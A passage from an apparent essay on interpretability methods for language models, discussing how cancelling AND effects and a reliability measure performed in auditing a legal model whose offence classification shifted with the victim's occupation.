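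Chen and colleagues also found that positive and negative effects cancelled out by 63% to 98% in all but one combination of model and dataset. They interpret this as a sign of noise and ambiguity, but cancellation can also be how a model takes context into account. Model C from the first section, which refuses "kill" unless "process" is present, can be described by an AND effect of 2 for "kill" and one of −2 for the pair, and these cancel completely in "kill process".

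Their most convincing example is an intervention that changes the victim's occupation in a case where two men rob someone at knifepoint. The occupation has no bearing on the offence, but SaulLM named the offence as robbery when the victim was a judge, a lawyer or a police officer, and answered "not mentioned" when the victim was a volunteer or a programmer. The text stayed natural and the correct verdict stayed the same, so the occupation clearly influenced this model's answer.

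The reliability measure largely missed this fault. In the versions with a judge and a volunteer, between 81% and 84% of the effects counted as reliable, about twice the share in the axe case, where the verdict was correct. One reason is that an AND effect can count as reliable even if it includes the occupation. The group of "occupation", "a day's work" and "belongings" qualifies because "belongings" is relevant, although the group's effect fell from 0.22 to 0.06 when the victim was changed from a judge to a volunteer. An auditor who looked only for low reliability would have investigated the axe case first and might never have changed the victim's occupation.
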